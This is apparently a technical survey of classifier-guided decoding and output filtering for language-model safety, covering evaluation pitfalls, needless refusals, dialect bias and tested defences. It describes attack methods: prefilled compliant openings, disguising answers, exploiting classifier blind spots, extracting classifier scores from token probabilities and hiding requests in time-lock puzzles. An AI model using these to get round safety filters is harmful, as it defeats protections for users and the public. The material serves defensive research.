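Diversity is usually the number of distinct words, word pairs or triples divided by the length of the text. It detects repetition, but a string of random words would also score well. Similarity to the unmodified answer shows how much the steering changed. Einbinder and colleagues convert both answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure the angle between them. Replacing a bomb recipe with a refusal gets a low score on this measure, while leaving the answer unchanged gets a perfect one.

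A language model usually judges helpfulness. When comparing two answers, it can favor the one it reads first, so *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) swaps their order half the time. Multiple-choice exams are a poor substitute. Coroi found that accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions fell by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, but the model had to reply with a single letter, which gives a toxicity classifier almost nothing to steer.

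To measure needless refusals, developers use harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest is a widely used set of these prompts. Counting stock phrases such as "I am sorry" is an easy way to find refusals, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found it less reliable for models that reason before answering. A judge model also needs a careful definition of what to count. In *Safety Mid-Training*, one judge treats a reply to a harmful request as safe if it is too vague to help, while another counts a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declines. A vague, unhelpful reply could therefore be counted as safe on harmful prompts and as an answer on harmless ones.

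### Separating answers that were already safe

Suppose a generator gives 900 safe and 100 unsafe answers. One method repairs 60 of the unsafe answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Another repairs 80 but makes 20 of the safe ones unsafe. Both end with 960 safe answers, so comparing their overall safety rates would not reveal the difference.

For HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues reported results separately for answers that had already been safe and answers that had been unsafe. ARGS and the two tilt-based methods reduced the safety, helpfulness and similarity of the already safe answers, while value-filtered decoding reduced them much less. The four methods performed about equally on the unsafe answers.

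Some of that difference could be due to chance. If a generator answers a prompt safely half the time, and a test selects a case where its first answer was safe, a second answer will still be unsafe half the time. This affects methods that rewrite every answer, but not filters that usually keep the original. Testers can measure the effect by drawing a second answer from the unmodified generator and scoring it as if it came from another method.

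Coroi separated prompts by whether steering could affect them. One version of the steering penalised only tokens whose toxicity exceeded what a particular user had accepted before. It reduced the gap between the answers' toxicity scores and the user's accepted level by 14.8% overall, and by 34.1% on the 13% of prompts where it was active. The overall reduction was small in absolute terms, from 0.0107 to 0.0091 on a scale from 0 to 1. The steered answer matched or improved on the unsteered one 88.8% of the time, but a method that did nothing would score 100% on that measure.

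### The detoxification experiments

Most published numbers on multiplicative steering come from older models that complete sentences instead of following instructions. The standard test uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic openings and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The main measure was the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

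In 2023, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* repeated the test with a newer version of Perspective API. Its method is an exponential tilt, and "strength" in the table is the tilt's λ. The last column gives the number of distinct word pairs divided by the text's length.

| Method | Toxic at least once, 2021 scores | Toxic at least once, 2023 scores | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 52.0% | 25.7% | 25.45 (2021), 11.31 (2023) | 0.85 |
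| GeDi | 21.7% | 5.5% | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 2.1% | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| Reward-augmented, strength 30 | | 2.6% | 12.69 | 0.81 |
| Reward-augmented, strength 100 | | 0.5% | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| Reward-augmented, strength 300 | | 0.1% | 19.97 | 0.76 |

Both papers report the same perplexities for GeDi and DExperts, so they presumably scored the same texts. But DExperts' toxic rate fell by a factor of six, apparently because the scoring service had changed. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable.

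The fluency comparison is even less reliable. DExperts raised perplexity by 27% over the 2021 baseline but nearly tripled it relative to the 2023 baseline. Reward-augmented decoding looks far more fluent than DExperts, but it sampled from the 20 most likely tokens, while DExperts used top-p sampling with p at 0.9. When reward-augmented decoding sampled from 50 tokens instead, its perplexity at a strength of 100 rose from 13.70 to 18.97, with almost no change in toxicity. Diversity scores can also mislead. GeDi had the highest score for distinct single words, 0.62 compared with 0.58 for GPT-2, despite having by far the worst perplexity.

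Human readers noticed a smaller difference in toxicity than the automatic measure shows. Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. The workers rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, and less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse. The gap is small partly because the automatic measure uses the worst of 25 continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, rates of 52% and 12.8% would mean that about 3% and 0.5% of single continuations were toxic, so most pairs would contain no toxic text.

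The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was also harder to steer than GPT-2. At a strength of 100, reward-augmented decoding left GPT-2 with a toxic rate of 0.5% and LLaMA with 8.1%. Getting LLaMA down to 1.9% took a strength of 500, which raised its perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6 and cut its diversity from 0.80 to 0.70. Deng and Raffel suspect the cause is the tokenizer, which the classifier shared with GPT-2 but not with LLaMA.

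Troshin and colleagues ran the same test on their faster low-rank version, which did about as well as the original. They checked the result with a toxicity classifier that anyone can download, so later researchers can repeat the test with the same classifier. They also used the MAUVE measure to compare the whole collection of guided text with the unguided text.

### Safe replies to toxic messages

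Arora and colleagues used a better test for a chatbot. They measured safety by having an independently trained classifier score its replies to toxic Wikipedia comments. They measured quality on ordinary conversations by word overlap with a human reply, which is crude because two good replies can share few words.

| Method | Replies classified as safe | Quality in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
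| Unmodified chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 |
| Choosing among finished replies | 74.6% | 0.153 |
| DIRECTOR, language model frozen | 77.5% | 0.157 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 |
| DIRECTOR with the extra loss | 93.3% | 0.158 |

People who read 150 pairs of replies judged 107 of DIRECTOR's safe, compared with 54 of the unmodified chatbot's. They preferred DIRECTOR's reply in 67 pairs and the unmodified chatbot's in 17.

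Most of DIRECTOR's advantage seems to come from retraining the generator rather than from multiplying token probabilities. A separate safety classifier is supposed to make that retraining unnecessary. With its language model frozen, DIRECTOR was only three points ahead of choosing among finished replies. FUDGE, which also multiplies token probabilities, barely beat the unmodified chatbot.

### What tests on instruction-tuned models add

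Einbinder and colleagues' experiments and Coroi's thesis, both from 2026, used models trained to follow instructions. Such models already refuse many harmful requests, so steering has less room to improve them and can do more damage. Neither study's main results include the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful, so needless refusals, the side effect users might notice most, remain poorly measured.

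Coroi's examples also show a cost that perplexity doesn't measure. A classifier that scores words for toxicity can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. Asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model dwelt on conquests and on extremists who misuse its teachings, while the steered model wrote about compassion and tolerance. Coroi counts this as a success because the score for attacks on identity fell from 0.28 to 0.06. The new answer is just as fluent, but it is less useful to a reader who wanted to know about the disputed history.

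### How multiplication produces refusals

Refusals are the easiest text to score as safe. Once an answer begins with "Sorry", nearly every likely continuation is harmless, so the prefix score is close to 1. The start of an answer to a question about poisons gets a lower score, even if the user is asking how to keep a dog away from them.

Suppose the generator would begin a helpful answer 95% of the time and a refusal 5%, and the classifier scores the refusal at 0.99. The table gives the chance of a refusal when the classifier scores the helpful opening at 0.95, and when alarming words in the prompt lower that score to 0.60.

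| Exponent | Refusals, helpful opening at 0.95 | Refusals, helpful opening at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 88.7% |
| 30 | 15.4% | Almost 100% |

The plain soft product does little damage even with the wrong score, but a large exponent turns the same error into near-certain refusal. GeDi's default exponent is 30, although it averages over the length of the text, which makes its scores differ less than these. A hard threshold can be just as abrupt. A cutoff of 0.5 leaves the refusal rate at 5%, but a cutoff of 0.7 raises it to 100%.

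Correct scores can also produce refusals, and often should. If most of the generator's safe replies to a prompt are refusals, the soft product will mostly yield refusals. A refusal is a problem when it happens because the classifier scored a harmless answer as dangerous.

### How multiplication produces broken text

Sometimes the user should get a clean refusal, but steering produces something worse. When the classifier blocks a dangerous answer partway through, only unlikely continuations remain, as with the five-character word limit earlier. These rarely include a refusal, because models seldom start one mid-sentence, and the classifier's scores don't provide a plan for a better answer.

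*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The failure is harder to notice when the reply is fluent but never addresses the subject directly. As noted above, such a reply can count as safe without counting as a refusal.

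A program can avoid some of this by stopping when the normaliser gets too low and replacing the draft with a fixed refusal. It can't do that cleanly if the user has already seen part of the draft, so an output filter has a practical advantage here.

### Biased classifiers and minority dialects

Toxicity classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless text by or about minority groups. Xu and colleagues trace this to the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with the toxic label.

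They tested the effect on GPT-2 Medium with harmless tweets in African-American English and equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. Perplexity here measures how poorly the steered model predicts text that people wrote, so a high value means the model would rarely write that way. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-Aligned English ones. As they increased GeDi's exponent, the ratio rose to almost 400. With Dathathri and colleagues' method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

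If a classifier scores a dialect word at 0.50 and its standard equivalent at 0.95, the soft product roughly halves the dialect word's probability relative to the standard word's. Raising the scores to the 5th power divides this relative probability by about 25 instead, and raising them to the 10th power divides it by more than 600.

Crowdworkers also compared how four detoxification methods and the unmodified GPT-2 continued 100 tweet openings. All four methods did worse on African-American English in topic, fluency and style, including one that kept the least toxic of ten finished continuations. Filtering finished text therefore doesn't remove a classifier's bias. Some of the general loss in quality may come from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets.

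In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed text with high toxicity scores from a model's training data. The model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but it worsened more on text about female actors than male actors, and more on African-American English than White-Aligned English. They changed the training data rather than the decoding, but they used the same kind of biased score.

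They also prove that perplexity can miss severe bias in an output filter. Suppose the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. No text can then become rarer by more than a factor of 1/ε, and for a text of n tokens, the average loss per token rises by at most

−log(ε) ÷ n

A filter could make 100-token texts about women a hundred times rarer while raising their perplexity by less than 5%, because their average log loss per token would rise by only ln(100)/100 ≈ 0.046. Developers should therefore measure how often the system writes about each group, as well as perplexity.

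Both experiments used models from before instruction tuning became standard, so the effect may be larger or smaller now, but its cause remains. Coroi warns that both classifiers in the 2026 thesis have known biases against text about identity, and the results aren't broken down by dialect or group.

### Why the guiding classifier shouldn't judge the results

Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, half of them unsafe. The guiding classifier accepts all 50 safe drafts and mistakenly accepts five unsafe ones, so 9.1% of the 55 accepted drafts are unsafe. Measuring that rate with the same classifier would give 0%, because it misses all five. A separate classifier that misses a tenth of unsafe texts, independently of the first, would give about 8.2% on average. A similar classifier that misses four of the same five would give 1.8%.

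Steering makes the problem worse than simple filtering does, because it searches for high-scoring text at every token. The detoxification results probably look better because of this, since Liu and colleagues and Deng and Raffel trained their models on comments that Jigsaw released and then scored the results with Jigsaw's own classifier. Arora and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, and Coroi used different classifiers for steering and scoring, but classifiers trained on similar data can still share mistakes.

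A separate classifier can also overestimate the harm that remains. When Welbl and colleagues had people check text from strongly detoxified models that scored above 0.75 on Perspective API, most of it wasn't toxic. Of the continuations from their most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering such scores further might remove only harmless text about gay people.

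The same experiments compared filtering with steering. When the unmodified model wrote 25 continuations of each non-toxic prompt, at least one was toxic for 44% of prompts. Dathathri and colleagues' steering method reduced this to 25%. A simple filter that took up to four drafts reduced it to 5%, and using both reduced it to 3%, so the filter alone achieved most of the reduction. The comparison is indirect because this form of steering changes the model's activations instead of multiplying its probabilities.

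### Training the generator to suit the filter

A filter makes most of its mistakes on borderline answers. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose training the generator to avoid them. Their method, Boundary Guidance, which dates from 2025, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

helpfulness + |t − 0.5|

where t is the guard's estimated probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer at 0.5 earns nothing from the second term. Answers at 0.02 and 0.98 both earn 0.48, because the filter can confidently release one and block the other.

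They trained four models on 7,880 ordinary, harmful and jailbreak prompts, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged the complete system, giving each blocked answer the lowest helpfulness score and the best harmlessness score. The table compares each model with its untrained version behind the same filter.

| Model | Change in helpfulness | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
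| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.03 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. Helpfulness declined in only one, and that decline was not statistically significant. The three larger models did about as well without the helpfulness term. Without it, the smallest model began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The tendency toward refusals seen in decoding can therefore also occur in training.

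The results depended on the guard's quality. With ShieldGemma-2B and no helpfulness term, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Another variant rewarded more blatantly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, to make them easier for the filter to catch. The filter still missed some, and the 14-billion-parameter model's harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could also encourage harmful answers that the guard wrongly scores as very likely to be safe.

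The Boundary Guidance paper doesn't compare its method with token-by-token steering, so it isn't clear which is better. Its results do mean that a filtered generator without this training is a weak baseline for anyone able to train the generator, and the trained system needs no classifier calls during generation. The argument about borderline answers also applies to token thresholds. A threshold leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted tokens unchanged, so a generator that tends towards harmful text may keep producing text that only just passes. Multiplying by the classifier's scores favors safer tokens even among those that would pass a threshold.

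### A minimal test

A developer can measure these costs with a fairly small experiment:

1. Collect at least 500 prompts of each of three kinds: ordinary requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and harmful requests. With 500 prompts, a refusal rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.
2. Generate two answers per prompt with the unmodified model. Use the first to sort prompts into those answered safely and unsafely, and the second to measure how much changes by chance.
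3. Run the steered system at several strengths, and an output filter with the same classifier and a similar computing budget. Keep the temperature, top-k and top-p settings the same throughout.
4. Have a judge unrelated to the guiding classifier label every reply as a useful answer, a clear refusal, an evasion or broken text, and separately as safe or unsafe. Swap the order in any paired comparison.
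5. Report all results separately for the three kinds of prompt and for answers that were safe and unsafe to begin with. Give the worst 1% of perplexities as well as the average.
6. Repeat the ordinary requests in other dialects and with different identity groups, and compare refusals, quality and how often the answers mention each group.
7. Have people who know those dialects read a random sample, along with the replies on which the judge and the guiding classifier disagree most.

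## Testing against deliberate attacks

An attacker studies the system and picks a prompt because it might get through, rather than drawing one at random from a test set. If that prompt fails, the attacker tries another.

By changing the prompt, a user can raise u, the share of the generator's drafts that are unsafe, or m, the share of unsafe drafts that the classifier misses. Suppose u is 10% and m is 5% for an ordinary harmful request. A filter that refuses after one failed draft would release an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time. If a jailbreak raises u to 100%, the rate becomes 5%. If disguising the answer as harmless also raises m to 60%, the rate becomes 60%.

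Attackers can also repeat themselves. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.5%, this is 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000.

Disguises do reduce the model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam using two attacks that break up the question and obscure the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

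### Why calibration offers little protection

Calibration describes averages over texts from a particular source. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic and gives each of 100,000 answers a 0.99 probability of being safe, so about 1,000 of them are unsafe. If those 1,000 have something in common, such as a language the classifier handles poorly, an attacker who notices can ask only for answers of that type. Every answer the attacker receives may then be unsafe and still score 0.99, while the classifier remains calibrated on everyone else's traffic.

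None of the combination rules helps with such answers. The soft product barely changes their probability, and any reasonable threshold or filter accepts them. Refitting the temperature doesn't help either, because it treats all texts with the same score alike. WildGuard's poor calibration on jailbreak prompts, described earlier, shows that scores can also become unreliable on attacks that the classifier usually detects.

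### Mistakes that search finds without an attacker

Decoding with a classifier is a search for text that the classifier scores highly, so it can select unsafe text that the classifier wrongly scores as safe, even when the user means no harm. Suppose half of a generator's drafts are safe and score 0.95. Nearly all the unsafe drafts score 0.01, but one in 1,000 of them wrongly scores 0.99. If the program writes several drafts and returns the one with the highest score, it will return a wrongly scored unsafe draft whenever there is one among them.

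| Drafts compared | Chance that the returned draft is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The first ten drafts help a lot because at least one is almost always safe. Further drafts mainly add chances to include a mistake. A filter that returns the first draft scoring above 0.9 avoids this problem, because the share of its released answers that are unsafe stays at 0.1% however many retries it needs.

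A large exponent has a similar effect to a large number of drafts. In the same example, the global soft product gives an unsafe answer 1.1% of the time with an exponent of 1 and 0.12% with an exponent of 2. The rate then rises to 0.34% at an exponent of 30 and 5.8% at 100.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this rise and fall in quality when a program uses a learned reward to pick the best of N answers, and links it to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Its remedy, which estimates uncertain rewards pessimistically, kept improving results as N grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that picking the best of N has this problem when N is large. Both papers concern rewards in general, but a safety score can fail in the same way. Token-by-token decoding also involves many more comparisons than choosing among finished answers.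 With 200 candidates per token, a 300-token answer requires 60,000 scores.

### Defences built into decoding

Several groups have redesigned decoding to resist jailbreaks, though most of their systems don't multiply by a classifier's score. *SafeDecoding* (2024), an early example, mixes the generator with a copy that its developers fine-tuned to be safer. For the first few tokens, it gives each candidate the value

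G + α × (E − G)

where E is the safer copy's probability. It considers only tokens that rank highly with both models. If the safer copy gives U 0.01 and S 0.99, greedy decoding switches from U to S once α exceeds 0.45. The method worked well against four standard attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot with weak defences. A baseline called Expert-Classifier, which used the safer model to classify instead of to write, left success rates of 8% to 98%.

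SafeDecoding acts only on the first few tokens, so it fails when the attacker controls them. Some interfaces allow this by letting users write the opening of the answer. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested 330 harmful requests with openings of 10, 20 or 40 tokens that already complied with the request. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers about a third of the time, with or without SafeDecoding.

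Wang and colleagues' own method uses a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, trained to refuse even when a response has already begun harmfully. The small model drafts three tokens at a time for the large one to check, which also speeds up generation. Every seven tokens, the program calculates how many of the small model's tokens the combined system accepted. A high count suggests a harmless request, so the program keeps α at 0.3 and mostly uses tokens that both models favor. If the count is low, the program treats the request as a likely attack and raises α to 0.8, which admits tokens that either model favors. Between U and S, greedy decoding would pick U when α is 0.3 and S when it is 0.8.

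The method greatly reduced the success of attacks that supply the opening of the model's response. On Vicuna, however, three standard attacks still succeeded 8% to 18% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% under SafeDecoding. The method also lowered Llama-2-13B's score on school mathematics problems from 32.3% to 26.5%.

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a classifier that reads the generator's hidden states before the generator answers. The system refuses requests that look clearly harmful and sends those that look harmless to a retrained copy of the generator. For uncertain requests, it compares the two models at every token, mixing their probabilities when they agree and following the copy when they disagree.

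Much of the protection against supplied openings comes from the retraining. With Llama-3-8B, these attacks succeeded 3.3% to 5.5% of the time against the full system, but only 0.6% of the time when the retrained twin answered every request alone. The twin alone did worse than the full system on several other attacks. When the original generator answered the requests that the classifier judged harmless, the success rate rose to between 38% and 43%, so the classifier must have misjudged many attacks.

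*SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) inserts a hidden sentence into the answer instead of changing the probabilities. When a classifier scores the growing answer as unsafe, this sentence redirects the generator towards a safe one. The method relies on the generator's own safety training. It roughly halved unsafe answers from the standard Llama-3.1-8B but reduced them only from 98.5% to 93.5% in a version modified by others to remove its restrictions. In one setting, WildGuard both triggered the intervention and classified the results, but by Llama Guard's classifications, unsafe answers from the standard model also fell by about half.

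In the same experiments, Fonseca and colleagues tested a hard veto under attack. They modified FUDGE to give flagged tokens zero probability and to fall back to the least risky token if the classifier flagged every candidate. Unsafe answers fell only from 78.8% to 71.5%, while perplexity rose from 5.4 to 20.2. Asking the generator to check its finished answer and refuse if necessary reduced unsafe answers to 21.5%, but was much slower. The veto and the final check used different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vetoing tokens. The results do fit the earlier argument that a veto partway through a harmful answer leaves few good continuations.

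Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi filter the prompt in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*. They calculate which changes to the model's parameters would make it more likely to reply "Sure" and which would make it more likely to reply "Sorry", then measure how similar each set is to the changes for known unsafe prompts. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, the program forces the answer to start with a refusal. This guarantees only the first words of the answer. On XSTest, more unsafe prompts succeeded with this method (9.0%) than with ordinary greedy decoding (3.5%), but false refusals fell from 57.6% to 3.3%. The 57.6% is suspiciously high, since Wang and colleagues measured 20% to 27% for Llama-2-7B, and Chiniya and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases.

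| Method | How it acts | Attack success without and with it | Side effect without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Mixes two models | Vicuna, four attacks: 88–100%, then 0–4% | Needless refusals, Llama-2-7B: 20.0%, then 28.4% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Mixes, and switches between two mixing rules | Llama-2-7B, supplied openings: 33–35%, then 4–10% | Needless refusals, Llama-2-7B: 20.0%, then 20.8% |
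| SafeThinker | Refuses, switches models or mixes them | Qwen2.5-7B, five attacks: 28–85%, then 0–9% | Conversation score out of 10: 7.0, then 6.9 |
| SafeNudge | Inserts hidden text | Llama-3.1-8B, supplied openings: 79%, then 42–45% | Instruction-following score: 61%, then 55–56% |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Forces a refusal opening | Three models, ToxicChat: 32%, then 27% | Needless refusals, ToxicChat: 15.5%, then 2.5% |

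These figures come from fixed prompt lists or from attacks aimed at the underlying model, not from attacks adapted to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which criticises this practice, designed attacks around 12 well-known defences and broke all of them fully or substantially. The success rates in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

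### Filters tested by human attackers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone much tougher tests. They stop an answer instead of steering it, and are mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, described its architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a successful strategy. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

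The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but the human attackers hadn't targeted this version, so the strongest evidence of robustness applies only to the prototype.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design was weak when an answer's meaning depended on the prompt, because its output classifier received only the answer. They replaced it with a classifier that takes both as input. To save computation, they then used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and sends suspicious cases to a better one. The first classifier never refuses anything by itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. In the final version, a probe on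 the generator's hidden states does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage.

In the table, an attack counts as serious if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's for more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, older classifiers = 100% | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
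| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older classifiers increased the computation needed to run the language model by 23.7%, the final system would increase it by roughly 0.8%. The saving in computation is clearer than the gain in robustness. If the oldest and newest systems had the same true failure rate and attempts were independent, the newest would still do this well about 15% of the time. The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Experts working outside the bounty programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

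This is still better evidence than there is for the decoding defences, because people spent thousands of hours adapting their attacks to these systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding classifier signals directly into sampling as future work, so their results don't show how well multiplying the model's probabilities by the classifier's scores would perform.

### What stopping and rerouting reveal

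When a streaming filter flags an answer as harmful, it stops the answer, and the user keeps only the text already shown. A decoder that reroutes the answer keeps searching for text the classifier will accept, which gives the classifier more chances to accept harmful text by mistake. Rerouting handles false alarms better, since a harmless answer may change slightly instead of ending halfway through.

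Stopping an answer also shows an attacker that it triggered the filter and roughly where, so they can change the prompt and see whether the next answer gets further. It gives the operator a clear event to log, too. Rerouting is less obvious, especially if the program hides its intervention, as SafeNudge does.

However, a soft product can reveal much more if the user can see token probabilities. A token's guided probability is G × V ÷ Z. Dividing it by the generator's own probability, G, leaves V ÷ Z, and Z is the same for every candidate. Anyone who has both sets of probabilities can therefore work out the classifier's relative score for every token. A provider that multiplies by a classifier's scores should not return the resulting probabilities to users.

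### A limit on filters outside the model

Better training can make a classifier harder to fool, but outside filters have a theoretical limit on what they can guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, the paper constructs a language model and a source of harmful prompts. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter can query the model during training but can't see its weights or internal states during use. It also has to accept harmless prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything.

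The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many processors. The standard example multiplies two primes to get n, then asks for the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. The exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and its remainder on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes, only the puzzle's creator has this shortcut.

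The construction locks a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle, then uses the locked request to determine the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. The specially built model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, while a faster filter can't detect it. If the model instead shares a secret key with the attacker, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A version with a published key assumes public-key encryption. Both keyed versions defeat even filters that are slower than the model, as long as the filters run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

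Another theorem covers output filters, including ones that run longer than the model. It assumes that harm depends on a rule that neither the model nor the filter has access to, so it applies when an answer's danger shows only in its consequences. It doesn't cover a plainly worded bomb recipe, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

These theorems also limit an external classifier whose scores multiply the generator's probabilities. If the classifier gave the harmful texts noticeably lower scores on average than the harmless ones, a filter could use that difference to tell them apart, which the proof rules out. The average scores must therefore be almost the same, and no exponent or threshold can use them to separate the texts. However, the proof doesn't cover the decoder's changes to the text, which might scramble a hidden message by accident.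 Ball and colleagues prove a result about filters that make edits, but it concerns edits to prompts and depends on a watermark that survives them.

The models in these proofs are contrived, so the theorems are little help in predicting how often ordinary jailbreaks will succeed. They rule out an efficient external filter that works for every model, but a classifier that reads the generator's internal states might do better. The specially built model has to decode the harmful request before following it, so its computations should contain a trace of the request, though finding that trace may be difficult. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that make harmful requests look harmless in a model's internal states. It also describes an attack on another internal defence that succeeded every time against both released models.

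### A test plan

None of these experiments uses the same classifier as a soft product, a token threshold and an output filter, so they can't show which of the three best resists attack. A direct comparison would go as follows:

1. Build all three systems from one generator and one classifier, with similar computing budgets. Let the output filter refuse after two failed drafts. Include the unguarded generator and a streaming filter for comparison.
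2. Fix the number of needless refusals before measuring safety. Cunningham and colleagues allowed 0.1% on a public set of conversations. Tune every system to add no more refusals than that to the generator's own. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points.
3. Attack each system separately. Tell the attackers how it works, and give them the same time, number of attempts and reward for each one. Use automated attacks as well as people, and try every successful prompt on the other systems.
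4. Have a judge unrelated to the classifier grade how much usable harmful information each answer contains, and have experts check the apparent successes. Sharma and colleagues found that their highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers.
5. Report the time and number of attempts before the first success, and the results for the most vulnerable question as well as the average.
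6. Test the complete service. In Sharma and colleagues' trial, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one report briefly looked like a universal jailbreak.
7. Keep some types of attack out of development for a final test, and repeat the attacks whenever the generator, the classifier or the decoding settings change.
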